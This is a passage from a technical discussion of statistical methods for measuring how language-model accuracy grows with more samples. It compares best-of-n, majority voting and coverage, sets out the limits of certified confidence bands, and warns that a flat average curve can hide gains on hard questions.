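With 64 samples, best-of-n gained only three points and did worse than the vote. The bands are too wide to show that the vote was better, though the larger sample leaves little doubt that it was for these 100 questions. They do show, with at least 90% confidence, that coverage was more than 12 points above best-of-n.

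The extra rigor may not always be worth the effort. A common, easier method resamples the answers within each question. On 185 sets of stored answers and scores, its band missed the true curve in 58 of 925 runs (6.3%), only slightly more than the intended 5%.

A certified curve applies only to one fixed list of questions, up to the chosen number of samples, and depends on correct labels. Sarkar and Baichoo give a cautious allowance for extending it to new questions. At 95% confidence, this would widen a band based on 100 questions by another 20 points in each direction. Reducing the allowance to three points would take about 4,000 questions.

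A flat curve can also hide a large gain on hard problems. If 5% of the questions are very hard and extra samples raise accuracy on them from 0% to 50%, the average rises by only 2.5 points. In the 185 stored sets, the median curve came within about three points of its best value after only ten samples, but the small rise that remained could include a gain like this. To see it, a developer has to measure a separate curve for each level of difficulty.
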